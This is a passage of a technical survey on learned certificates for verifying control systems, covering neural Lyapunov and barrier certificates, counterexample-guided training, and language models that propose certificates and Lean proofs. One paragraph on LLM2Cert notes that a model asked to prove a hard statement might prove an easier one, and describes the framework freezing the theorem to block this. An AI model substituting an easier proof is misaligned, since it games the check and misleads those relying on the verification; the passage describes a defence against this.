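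A positive margin at the samples helps prevent violations between them. If the quantity inside a max changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within r of a sample, then a margin of L × r at the samples rules out violations everywhere. Real sampling is far too coarse to give this guarantee. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.0001, covering a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 would take about 6 × 10¹⁴ samples. The margin therefore makes the checker more likely to accept the candidate, but the checker is still necessary.

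### The first neural certificates

In 2020, Abate and colleagues used this recipe to find Lyapunov functions for polynomial systems with no neural controller. Their loss keeps giving a small reward after a sample meets its condition, which moves the candidate further from the edge of validity. In one example, ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y, and the task is to prove stability within a distance of 100 from the origin. The network has two hidden neurons that square their inputs, so it can represent functions such as V = x² + by². This V decreases along trajectories if

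by² > x²(y − 1) at every state except the origin.

The value b = 2500 works because (y − 1)/y² is at most 1/4 and x² is at most 10,000. With b = 2400, the condition fails only in two slivers near (99, 2) and (−99, 2), which together cover about 1/14,000 of the disc. A thousand random samples would miss both slivers more than nine times out of ten. An SMT solver searches the whole disc, so it can't miss them. In the published run, the solver refuted two candidates and proved the third.

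Abate and colleagues found that adding only the counterexample itself often makes the network overfit to that point, and the solver then returns a long series of counterexamples close to one another. They therefore also add random points near each counterexample.

Their timings also show that a bigger certificate network can be harder to verify. A single layer of 50 neurons covered a radius of 500 in 12 seconds, while networks with two hidden layers all timed out at a radius of 200. A bigger network can represent more functions, which gives training more freedom, but it also gives the solver a more complicated formula to decide.

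Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, extended the recipe to barrier certificates, again for systems with no neural controller. In continuous time the third condition applies only where B(x) = 0, and a random sample almost never lands exactly there, so they trained on a belt of states where B is close to zero. But training could then reduce the loss by reshaping B until no samples lay in the belt. They therefore rewarded samples in the belt that satisfied the condition instead of penalising those that violated it, so that keeping such samples there lowered the loss.

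The checker uses the non-strict condition that wrongly accepts B(x) = x³, so someone must separately check that the gradient of B is nonzero everywhere on the boundary.

### Training the controller as well

These early methods kept the system fixed and changed only the certificate. A neural controller can instead be trained together with the certificate network. The next state x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) depends on the controller's weights, so the gradient of the loss can update both networks.

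This makes the problem easier because a fixed controller may have no certificate. Suppose the controller in the running example outputs u = −0.1x near zero. Then x⁺ = 1.1x, so every nonzero state moves away from the target, and no Lyapunov function exists, however large the second network is. If training can change the gain k in u = −kx, raising k lowers the loss for V(x) = |x|, and V decreases at every step once k exceeds 0.2.

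Joint training came slightly before the work on fixed systems. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together and used dReal to find counterexamples. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), that method did not make the controller output the correct action at the target. The target is then not a resting point of the loop, and the claim of convergence is unsound. The offset of 0.003 that moved the running example's resting point to 0.005 is an error of this kind. Li and colleagues remove it by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output everywhere.

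Abate and several co-authors implemented the counterexample loop in a software tool, Fossil, in 2021. The first version synthesised Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. Abate describes an extended version from 2024 that handles a wider range of properties and can synthesise a controller along with the certificate.

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied joint training to a controller that had first learned by reinforcement learning to steer one spacecraft to another in a plane. The state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft must reach the docking region without exceeding a speed limit, which is about 0.2 metres per second close to the target and slightly higher further away.

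A barrier certificate would prove only that the spacecraft stays safe, even if it never docks. Mandal and colleagues use a combined certificate V that meets three conditions, for some constants α > β and ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β on every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α on every unsafe state;
- V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ ε on every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the trajectory reaches the goal, so the trajectory cannot enter the unsafe set on the way. V has a lower bound, so it can't fall by ε forever, and the trajectory must eventually reach the goal.

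The third condition also makes better use of counterexamples than the loss in the running example did. For a violating step from x to x⁺, gradient descent raises V(x) and lowers V(x⁺). If V(x) rises above β, the condition no longer applies to x. A network could therefore satisfy the condition trivially by assigning nearly every state a value above β. Only the first condition prevents this, so Mandal and colleagues made sure the training data included enough initial states outside the goal.

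They used two hidden layers of 20 neurons for the controller and two of 30 for the certificate, the smallest networks for which the loop finished in a reasonable time. The third condition contains V(x), π(x) and V(x⁺), so each query for it involves 160 ReLUs. The spacecraft dynamics are linear, which suits Marabou, the exact neural network verifier they used as the checker.

Even so, the basic method rarely worked. Mandal and colleagues tried five sizes of starting region, with five runs for each and a limit of 12 hours per run. Only one of the 25 runs produced a verified certificate, for the smallest region. The method succeeded much more often when they fixed V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe set, so that the network only had to learn the values in between. All five runs then succeeded for starting positions up to 2 metres from the target along each axis, as did two of five for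 3 metres and none for 4 or 5.

Chaining certificates extends the region they cover. A second controller steers the spacecraft from a larger region into the region that the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. A chain of five reached 11 metres in about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage.

The guarantee on docking time is very weak. The checker requires V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step (training aims for 10⁻⁴), so if the values of V span one unit, the certificate allows docking to take up to ten million steps. In simulations run before certificate training, controllers with at least 16 neurons per layer took 50 to 60 steps on average.

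### What joint training gives up

The proof applies to the retrained controller, not the one that reinforcement learning produced. The loss that Mandal and colleagues use for retraining has no term for the original reward, so retraining can degrade other things the controller had learned to do well, such as saving fuel. With chained certificates, the verified system consists of several controllers and a rule for switching between them. An engineer can't use joint training to certify a controller that is already in service or that another company supplied.

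In return, joint training can produce proofs that cover much larger regions. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) trains controllers together with dissipativity certificates. These are like Lyapunov functions, except that their value may rise by as much as outside disturbances can account for. The certified regions were up to 78 times as large as those from a method based on matrix inequalities. Because this compares two whole methods, it doesn't by itself show how much of the gain came from training the controller.

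### Certifying a larger region

A stability proof may cover only a tiny part of the region where the controller works. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the target. In the running example, this region is |x| < 5, so a certificate for |x| ≤ 0.1 would be valid but of little use.

Li and colleagues address this with a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W that is 0 at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. One way to build such a function is to add up the distance from the target along the trajectory and squash the total into the range from 0 to 1. In the running example, the total is 4.5 for a trajectory that starts at 2, about 25 from 4, about 83 from 4.9, and infinite from 5, where the state never moves. Applying tanh(0.01 × total) turns these into 0.05, 0.24, 0.68 and 1.

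A recursion lets us compute W without simulating every trajectory until it converges. The total from state 4 is 4 plus the total from the next state, 3.8, so training can compare the network's values at two nearby moments. Li and colleagues found that simulating even 0.01 seconds of motion was useful.

Li and colleagues also use W to choose where to sample. In their cart-pole system, in which a moving cart balances a pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all uniform samples would fall outside it. They draw one batch of samples from states where the current network's value is low and another from states where it is close to 1. They also enlarge the box during training so that it contains the whole of every simulated trajectory that converges. A second stage then searches for counterexamples and corrects the network, as in CEGIS.

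All the controllers in their experiments are neural networks in continuous time, trained jointly with V. α,β-CROWN did the formal checking.

| System | State dimensions | Evidence | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four systems in six settings, including a pendulum | 2 | Formal proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Formal proof | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Proof that the loop cannot leave V ≤ 0.2; otherwise a failed search for counterexamples | 58 hours for the proof |
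| Two other aircraft models | 6 | Failed search for counterexamples | not reported |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged | not reported |

On the two-dimensional systems, dReal took between 30 and 10,000 times as long. The time rose from seconds to 21 hours with only two more dimensions.

The paper reports a region up to 150,000 times larger than earlier methods found, but that figure comes from the planar quadrotor, where the large region has no formal proof. The largest proved gain is about 330 times, on the cart-pole, where the earlier method had succeeded in only one of five runs. The earlier methods also worked in discrete time, so the results are not fully comparable.

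The same experiments show that a failed search for a certificate is weak evidence that the controller is unstable. When Li and colleagues stopped after the first stage on the cart-pole, all sampled trajectories converged in every run, so every run passed the simulation test, but none produced a valid certificate. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer searches still found violations of the certificate conditions. The controllers may well be stable, and the failures may be due entirely to V.

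### Disturbances and modelling errors

A certificate for exact dynamics can become invalid if a slight push changes the next state. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) therefore strengthens the third condition that Mandal and colleagues use, requiring V to fall by at least ε from x to every state within a distance δ of the predicted next state. In the running example, let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.5 and V(x) = |x|. From every state with |x| between 0.5 and 4, V falls by at least 0.2 per step. A push smaller than 0.2 can't cancel that decrease, so the system still reaches the goal.

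The general rule uses the certificate's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much V can change per unit of distance. If V falls by at least ε without disturbances, it still falls by at least ε − L × δ with them. A certificate with a smaller L therefore tolerates larger disturbances, provided that V still falls by at least ε without them.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training for this:

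- search for the worst disturbance at each sample and penalise the violation there;
- require an extra decrease of L × δ at each sample;
- penalise the network if an upper bound on L, computed from its weights, exceeds a chosen limit.

They tested these on a pendulum and on the spacecraft docking task. The pendulum controller had two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, and the docking controller had two of 20 each. The certificates had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, and Marabou again did the checking. The pendulum's equations contain a sine, so they gave Marabou piecewise-linear bounds that enclose the true dynamics.

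Limiting L gave the best certified results. The largest certified disturbance rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084 on the pendulum, a factor of 5.6 (the paper gives the 460% increase as "4.6 times"), and from 0.0094 to 0.0172 in docking. These bounds come from checking the stronger condition directly. The Lipschitz rule alone would guarantee only about 0.0012 for the pendulum and 0.005 for docking, because it assumes that V is as steep everywhere as the upper bound on L allows. The rule is useful during training but is a poor substitute for the direct check.

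Every pendulum controller reached its goal in every simulated run with random disturbances of up to 0.05, so random testing would not have revealed the difference between the methods. With disturbances of only 0.01 chosen to raise V as much as possible, the controller from standard training succeeded in 39% of runs, while those from the three new methods succeeded in 69% to 89%.

A robust certificate also applies to a real system whose dynamics an engineer has estimated from data, provided the estimated model's one-step prediction error never exceeds δ. The engineer still has to establish that bound for every state the proof covers, and 0.0084 leaves little room for error. Sensor errors need separate treatment because they change the action the controller chooses, and Wang and colleagues leave them to future work.

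In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) let the size of the disturbance depend on the state. They also train the controller and the certificate together, using networks whose second and third derivatives have known bounds. These bounds speed up branch and bound. With a bound on the slope alone, the uncertainty about a function's value in a box shrinks in proportion to the box's width. If the checker also computes the slope at the centre and has a bound on the second derivative, the uncertainty shrinks with the square of the width, so the checker can often accept larger boxes.

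Another way to handle high dimensions is to use a certificate with a restricted shape instead of a general certificate network. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan train a neural controller so that a convex set with flat faces is invariant. They build a larger system whose state describes the positions of the faces. If the rates of change at a single point of that system have the right signs, no face moves outwards, and the original loop cannot leave the set. Checking one point takes so much less computation than searching a whole region that the method scales to more than 50 state dimensions. However, a loop can be safe without having any invariant set of this shape, and the method cannot certify such a loop.

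### Neural proofs for other properties

Researchers can use functions to prove many properties besides safety and stability. Abate calls the general pattern a *neural proof*, which combines a *proof rule* with a certificate. The proof rule is a theorem that the system has a certain property if a function with certain features exists. The certificate is a trained network that a checker has shown to have those features. Proving a new kind of property requires a new rule, which changes the loss and the proof obligations but not the loop between training and checking.

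Computer scientists have long used such rules to prove that programs terminate. A *ranking function* assigns each state a number that is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the program stops. Since the number can't fall forever, the program must stop.

The rule also applies to digital circuits, where the state is the values in the registers and there is usually no neural controller. Suppose a circuit has two counters, i and j. At each clock tick j falls by 1, unless j is 0, in which case i falls by 1 and j returns to 15. The circuit finishes when both are 0. Neither counter falls at every tick, but 16i + j does. A network with a single linear neuron can learn this function from sampled ticks. If it learned 10i + j instead, the value would rise by 5 at each reset. A small sample might miss this error because resets are only one tick in 16, but a solver that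 covers all register values would find it. Invariants for circuits follow the same pattern, with a trained function that separates the register values the circuit can reach from the forbidden ones.

When disturbances are random, a certificate's conditions have to be about averages, because an unlucky series of disturbances may defeat any controller. The usual certificate is a *supermartingale*, a function whose expected value at the next step is no higher than its current value. If a supermartingale V is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state and is at most 0.01 on every initial state, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. The same reasoning shows that a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 coins. Supermartingales are harder to check because the checker has to bound the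 average of a network's output over all possible disturbances instead of its value at one next state.

Abate lists similar rules for reaching a goal while avoiding danger, for repeatedly returning to a set of states, and for eventually staying in a set. The most general rules cover requirements such as "after every fault, the drone eventually returns to base". They pair the system with an automaton that tracks how much of the requirement the run has met, and the certificate depends on the states of both the system and the automaton.

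Under most of these rules, a certificate proves the property, but a system can have the property without having a certificate of the required kind. For some probabilistic properties, researchers have shown that a suitable certificate exists whenever the property holds. Even then, a given network may be unable to represent that certificate, or training may not find it.

Abate identifies scalability as an acute need and describes one way to avoid the solver. Rickard, Abate and Margellos replace the solver with a statistical guarantee that they derive from the training samples. Their method doesn't need a model of the system, but the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, whereas a sound checker proves that the certificate holds at every state.

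## How do language models propose complete certificates?

A certificate network starts from random weights for each new system and learns about the system only from samples. A language model can instead take the equations for the dynamics, the initial set and the unsafe set as text, and write a certificate as a short formula with every number filled in. Short formulas are also easier to check because they add no ReLUs to the query.

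So far, researchers have tried this on computer programs and on systems with symbolic controllers. None of the results below is about a neural controller.

### The precedent in software

A *loop invariant* is software verification's version of an inductive invariant. It is a statement about a program's variables that holds before a loop starts and after each pass through it. A loop invariant proves a desired property if it implies that property when the loop ends.

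Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a short C program as an example in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*. A variable a starts at 0 and a counter j runs from 1 to m. Each pass either adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The claim to prove is that |a| ≤ m at the end. This claim is not a loop invariant, because a pass that starts with a = m can end with a = m + 1, much as 5.9 stepped to 6.08 in the running example. The statements |a| ≤ j − 1 and j ≤ m + 1 are together stronger than the claim, and they form a loop invariant that proves it.

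GPT-4o proposed the first statement, |a| ≤ j − 1, but left out the second, which bounds j from above. Without that bound, the verifier can establish only that j > m when the loop ends, so j − 1 could be much larger than m. When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced |a| ≤ j − 1 with the original claim, |a| ≤ m, which is not preserved from one pass through the loop to the next.

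Their tool, LORIS, gives more specific feedback:

1. The language model writes a step-by-step proof, in ordinary language, of the condition that failed.
2. A second session of the model translates each step into a logical implication.
3. An SMT solver checks each implication separately. In the example, the proof contained the step "j > m, so j = m + 1", which is false because j could be m + 2.
4. The model learns which step was wrong and revises its invariants. In the example, it added j ≤ m + 1.

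Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, runs the final check, so a mistranslated step can only waste a round. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 18 errors.

LORIS, run with GPT-4.1 five times on each of 460 single-loop C programs, solved 445 in at least one run and 93.1% in an average run. GPT-4.1 found a correct invariant without feedback at least once for 305 of the 445, and needed feedback for the other 140. Two earlier tools that return counterexamples instead of reasoning errors solved 414 and 409 programs with the same model. On 50 further programs with nonlinear properties, LORIS solved 45 and the other two solved 25 and 42. The extra reasoning uses more tokens, but a solved program cost only about four cents. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a stronger model may need less feedback.

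This feedback can't fix some of the remaining failures. In one program, a flag determines whether k stays at 0 or j stays equal to 2k + 2. The model proposed "k = 0 or j = 2k + 2", which is always true but not inductive, because it doesn't record which case belongs to which value of the flag. The model should have added the flag to the invariant, but it weakened the invariant to a statement about remainders after division by 4. Every pass through the loop preserves that statement, but it is too weak to prove the property. The solver can identify a false step in a proof, but its feedback doesn't show that the invariant needs to be stronger.

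### BarrierBench, step by step

The same approach also applies to dynamical systems, although their variables are real numbers and their equations are often nonlinear. BarrierBench, which Taheri and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026, contains 100 systems with one to eight dimensions. In 68 of them the control input is left unspecified, so the language model has to propose both a barrier certificate and a controller, written as a formula in the state variables.

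Their framework handles each system as follows.

1. **Retrieval.** A program searches a database of solved systems for ones with the same dimension, type of time, linearity and shapes of the initial and unsafe sets. A language model picks the most similar one, and its certificate goes into the prompt as an example, with a warning not to copy it.
2. **Proposal.** The language model writes a certificate B and, where necessary, a controller. The prompt rules out undetermined constants, so the answer is a complete formula and not a template.
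3. **Sample check.** A program evaluates the conditions at 5,000 points: 30% from the initial set, 30% from the unsafe set and 40% from the whole state space. A violation at a single point is enough to reject the candidate. This is much cheaper than calling a solver.
4. **SMT check.** Z3, Yices or cvc5 searches for a state that violates one of the conditions.
5. **Refinement.** If the check fails, the model receives the violated conditions and the counterexamples. In the first two refinements it adjusts only coefficients. In the next two it may add or remove terms that couple variables, without raising the degree.

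After four failed refinements, the model starts again with a different structure. It can do this up to five times, so the framework can test up to 25 candidates per system. Each verified certificate goes into the database and can serve as an example for later systems.

With Claude Sonnet 4, a single prompt solved 41 of the 100 systems and the full framework solved 90. With GPT-4o, the single prompt solved 17 and the framework solved 46. Both models date from 2025 or earlier and have long been surpassed by newer ones, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

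Most of the improvement came from repeated attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4, the framework solved 49 systems on its first attempt. That attempt differs from the single prompt mainly in the retrieved example, so retrieval may account for about eight of the additional systems. The other 41 additional systems needed at least a second candidate. The comparison is between one attempt and up to 25, so it doesn't separate the effect of the counterexamples from the effect of more attempts.

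The ten unsolved systems have complicated nonlinear dynamics, some combining trigonometric and exponential terms. The model found no candidate that met all the conditions for some of these systems, and the solvers timed out or returned inconclusive results for others.

For the SMT step, the framework sometimes replaces sines or exponentials in the dynamics with Taylor approximations. An unsat answer then applies only to the approximate system unless the checker also bounds the approximation error, as the earlier example with sin x showed.

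### A published certificate, checked by hand

One of the certificates that Taheri and colleagues print is for a four-dimensional linear system with no control input:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4.5, ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 3, ẋ₃ = −0.5x₃, ẋ₄ = −0.3x₄

The language model proposed

B(x) = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25.

The set B ≤ 0 is a ball of radius 5 around the point (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0), where all four rates of change are zero. The system therefore rests at the centre of the ball. To check the boundary condition, let a = x₁ − 4.5 and b = x₂ − 1.5. Then ȧ = −a and ḃ = a − b, so B changes at the rate

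2a(−a) + 2b(a − b) − x₃² − 0.6x₄² = −2a² + 2ab − 2b² − x₃² − 0.6x₄².

The terms in a and b equal −a² − b² − (a − b)², so the whole expression is at most −0.6(a² + b² + x₃² + x₄²). On the boundary B = 0, the sum in brackets is 25, so B falls at a rate of at least 15 and no trajectory can leave the ball.

In the unsafe set, x₁ and x₂ both lie between 9 and 10, so a is at least 4.5 and b is at least 7.5, which makes B at least 51.5. For the initial set, the paper prints only three intervals for the four variables: [1.75, 2.25] followed by [−0.1, 0.1] twice. If the missing interval repeats either of these, B is below −14 on the whole initial set. The certificate is then valid, and any number from 10.2 to 76 would have worked in place of 25.

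The constant matters more in one of their discrete-time examples. The next state is (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁), so the distance from the origin shrinks by a factor of 100 at every step. But the initial and unsafe sets are close together, and a certificate of the form x₁² + x₂² − c works only if c is at least 0.4625 and less than 0.5625; the model chose 0.5.

In a four-dimensional example, the language model chose the controller as well as the certificate. The system has one input for each state variable, with no limits on the inputs. The model's controller cancels most of a sine term in the dynamics and pushes every variable strongly towards zero. With this controller, B(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4 is an easy certificate, because the coupling between variables is too weak to overcome this effect. Much of the difficulty of a real control problem comes from having fewer inputs than states and limits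 on each input.

### Training a model to write certificates

Taheri and colleagues use general-purpose models and change only the prompts. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, train a language model specifically to propose barrier certificates. The systems they study have polynomial dynamics and no neural controller.

Training requires many pairs of a system and a valid certificate, and no large collection existed. Ren and Zhao therefore start from the certificate and construct a system to match. They choose a random polynomial B and set

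f(x) = −∇B(x) + S(x)∇B(x),

where S is a *skew-symmetric* matrix, which turns every vector into one at right angles to it. The first term moves the state in the direction in which B falls fastest, and the second moves it sideways, along a surface where B is constant. The rate of change of B is therefore −|∇B|², which is never positive.

For example, let B = x₁² + 2x₂² − 1. Its gradient is (2x₁, 4x₂). Reversing the gradient gives (−2x₁, −4x₂), and a vector at right angles to it is (4x₂, −2x₁). Adding the two gives the system

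ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + 4x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 4x₂.

B changes at the rate −4x₁² − 16x₂² along the system's trajectories. A program completes the exercise by placing the initial set near the minimum of B and the unsafe set near the maximum of B on the edge of the domain. The language model receives the equations and the sets and must write B.

A complete candidate also simplifies the sum-of-squares check. Ren and Zhao use the condition

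∇B(x) · f(x) − λ(x)B(x) < 0 throughout the domain,

where λ can be any polynomial. On the boundary B = 0, the second term disappears and the usual condition remains. If B and λ are both unknown, the condition contains their product, and the resulting problem is very hard to solve in general. Once the language model has supplied B, only λ and some similar helper polynomials are unknown. The problem is then convex, and standard solvers handle it efficiently.

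Ren and Zhao report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical methods and outperforms a specialised neural method. However, the training data are biased, because B never increases anywhere in any of the constructed systems. Ren and Zhao create more examples by shifting, stretching or reflecting each axis, but these changes preserve the bias. For many real systems, every certificate increases somewhere away from the boundary, and the training data contain no such certificates.

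### LLM2Cert adds a proof assistant

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loop of proposing, checking and refining but changes the checking step. When the SMT solvers can't settle an obligation, a language model tries to write a formal proof of it in the proof assistant Lean. The framework handles Lyapunov functions as well as barrier certificates. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much newer than the models in BarrierBench.

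One of their examples is the system

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀, ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁,

where each input must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and a certificate together:

u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1.

A program turned this candidate into four obligations:

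- both inputs stay between −1 and 1;
- B ≤ 0 on the initial set;
- B > 0 on the unsafe set;
- B decreases along trajectories wherever B = 0.

After 5,000 sampled points showed no violation, cvc5 proved the first obligation and Z3 proved the second and third. All three are easy to confirm by hand, because |x/(1 + x²)| never exceeds 1/2, B is at most −0.64 on the initial set, and the unsafe disc is at least about 1.83 from the origin.

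The fourth obligation contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices don't support. dReal does, but it requires finite bounds on every variable, and the domain here is the whole plane. That left only cvc5, which reached its 30-second limit without an answer. The obligation therefore went to Lean.

The proof itself is short. Along trajectories of the closed loop, B changes at the rate

(1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ − 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) − 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) − 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

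Where B = 0, x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ is then at most 1/2, so the first term is at most 0.7. Neither denominator exceeds 2, so the two fractions add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The last term never raises the total, because a cosine is never below −1. The rate is therefore at most 0.7 − 1 = −0.3.

This proof uses only one fact about the cosine, its lower bound. A solver might have found the proof if the query had been written differently. Where B = 0, both variables lie between −1 and 1, so adding those bounds to the query would make dReal usable without changing the obligation. With a margin of 0.3, dReal would probably have returned unsat. Lean was therefore necessary in this example partly because of how the framework wrote the query.

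### Proof repair with a frozen theorem

A language model asked to prove a difficult statement might prove an easier one instead. LLM2Cert prevents this by having a program write the definitions and the statement in Lean, so the language model can write only the proof. The framework also rejects any proof that contains Lean's placeholder for a missing step or relies on an axiom beyond Lean's standard ones.

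In the example, the first proof failed because the model left out part of a lemma's name. The model then received the error message and a similar lemma from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In its second attempt, it used that lemma with the wrong syntax. It fixed the syntax in the third attempt, and Lean accepted the proof.

Cao and colleagues tested how much feedback matters for proof repair, using 26 obligations, from 19 systems, whose first proof had failed. For each obligation, they restarted the repair from the same failed proof with three kinds of feedback. With only notice that the proof had failed, the model repaired 1 of the 26. It repaired 17 with the raw messages from Lean's compiler and 21 with structured feedback, which classifies the error and gives its location, the remaining goal and, for an unknown name, matching lemmas from Mathlib.

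Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model Lean's error messages at all. The further gain from organising them was only four obligations, a small difference in a sample of 26. The pattern was similar for loop invariants in LORIS, where naming the false step helped and a general report of failure did not.

LLM2Cert also uses Lean to prove that the obligations imply safety or stability. This rules out unsound conditions like the one that accepted B(x) = x³ in the earlier example. The full result still depends partly on the SMT solvers, because the framework accepts their unsat answers without checking them in Lean.

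### What each checker contributed

On a benchmark of 105 systems, most of them from earlier papers, LLM2Cert verified 81, including eight of the ten that BarrierBench's framework had left unsolved. For each system, the language model could propose up to five candidates within a total of 40 minutes, and each Lean obligation was limited to six rounds of proof writing. A successful run took about eight minutes on average.

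Cao and colleagues found that the framework verified 57 systems with only SMT solvers as checkers and 60 with only Lean. With both checkers, it verified 63 on the first proposal, before any feedback. This was more than it verified with either checker alone, even with feedback and up to five proposals. With a model this capable, adding a second checker may help more than allowing further proposals.

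The language model proposed different candidates in each run, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the checker. Cao and colleagues therefore took the 81 certificates that the full framework had verified and gave every obligation from them to each checker separately, with up to 15 minutes per obligation.

| Checker | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) | All (81) | Mean time per verified certificate |
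|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT only | 41 | 18 | 59 | 3.7 seconds |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 64 | 9.7 minutes |
| Full framework | 41 | 40 | 81 | 2 minutes |

The last row shows 81 because the test used only certificates that the full framework had already verified. Of these, the SMT solvers alone verified 59 and Lean alone verified 64. The solvers verified every certificate for a polynomial system but fewer than half of the others. More time hardly helped them, since they verified 58 of their 59 with a limit of 30 seconds per obligation. Lean verified 21 of the 22 certificates that the solvers missed, but it ran out of time on others that the solvers had handled within seconds.

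The full framework chooses a checker for each obligation. A fixed rule sends polynomial obligations to SMT solvers. Lean receives any obligation that no solver can express, such as the condition that a Lyapunov function grows without limit in every direction. A language model chooses the checker for the rest. Of the 296 obligations, SMT solvers proved 253 and Lean proved 43, including 21 that Lean received after a solver had timed out or returned δ-sat.

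The language model's choices between SMT and Lean seem to add little. Cao and colleagues combined the records of separate runs to work out what would happen if every obligation went to SMT first and reached Lean only if the solvers failed. They found that this simpler rule would verify 80 of the 81 certificates and send only 26 obligations to Lean.

### Why 24 systems remained unverified

For each failed run, Cao and colleagues list the last event on record:

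- in 13 runs, a Lean step or the whole run exceeded its time limit;
- in six, no candidate that the program could read arrived in time;
- in three, the language model returned invalid output instead of a Lean proof;
- in one, the service that hosts the model refused a request because there had been too many;
- in one, the model reported that it could not complete the proof.

These events show where a run stopped but not whether its candidate was valid. Three of the runs also contain a confirmed violation of another obligation, so at least one candidate in each of them was invalid. The other runs that reached Lean may have had a valid certificate but no finished proof, so a longer time limit might raise the total.

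### No results yet for a given neural network

The controllers in BarrierBench and LLM2Cert are formulas, and the language model often proposes them along with the certificate. As with joint training, this makes the task easier. LLM2Cert prompts the model to try constant and linear controllers before nonlinear ones. If the input in the running example had no limit, a language model could propose u = −1.2x, which takes every state to 0 in a single step. There would then be a one-line proof that every interval around 0 is invariant.

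When the controller is an existing neural network, the language model has to find a certificate for whatever that network does. LLM2Cert's obligations already refer to one specific controller, so in principle a trained network could replace the formulas for u₀ and u₁, but this would make certificates harder to propose and to check. The small docking controller that Mandal and colleagues verified has more than 500 weights, and nobody has shown that a language model can infer a controller's behaviour from its weights. The proof in the cosine example also relied on a short expression for the rate of change of B, and with a neural controller that expression would contain every neuron.

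As of October 2026, no published work appears to use a language model to propose a certificate for a given trained network. In their review of related research, Cao and colleagues cite only BarrierBench and Ren and Zhao's work as cases where language models propose barrier certificates, and neither involves a neural controller.

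## What changes when the model proposes only a template?

The language models in BarrierBench and LLM2Cert had to choose every number in a certificate as well as its form. One wrong number can invalidate a candidate whose form is right, and optimisers are usually better than language models at finding numbers. A model can instead propose only a template and leave the coefficients to a solver. BarrierBench's framework partly separates these tasks, because its first refinements change only coefficients, but the language model still picks them. Except for one method from 2020, the results below concern systems without a neural controller.

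### Choosing a form and choosing numbers

Suppose the model proposes the template |x| ≤ c for the running example. The set contains the initial states if c ≥ 2 and excludes the unsafe ones if c < 6. From the edge of the set, x = c, the next state is 1.2c − 1, which is at most c only if c ≤ 5. Any c from 2 to 5 therefore gives an inductive invariant. A model that had to choose c as well might output 5.5 and fail, even though the template was right.

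The solver can also choose a valid value of c that leaves wide margins, which make the final check easier. The set extends c − 2 beyond the initial states, and the successors of its states stay 1 − 0.2c inside its edge. At c = 2.5, both margins are 0.5.

A template also makes counterexamples more useful. The step from 5.5 to 5.6 gives the solver the constraint c < 5.5 or c ≥ 5.6. In the earlier example, gradient descent could only raise c, but a solver searches both ranges. If it tries larger values first, the next three steps of the same trajectory rule out those up to 6, and it must then try values below 5.5.

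### Fitting the coefficients

The "or" in that condition makes the search harder, because the allowed values of c form two separate intervals. Lyapunov functions avoid this problem. They must not increase anywhere in the region, whatever their value there. If V = c₁b₁ + … + cₙbₙ with fixed terms bᵢ, its rate of change is

c₁(∇b₁ · f) + … + cₙ(∇bₙ · f).

At a given state, every bᵢ and every ∇bᵢ · f is a number, so each condition on V is a linear inequality in the coefficients. The coefficients that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex set, and linear programming can find a point in it even with thousands of sampled states. The "never increases" condition for barrier certificates is also linear in the coefficients.

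An example from Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, shows why the result still needs a full check. The system is

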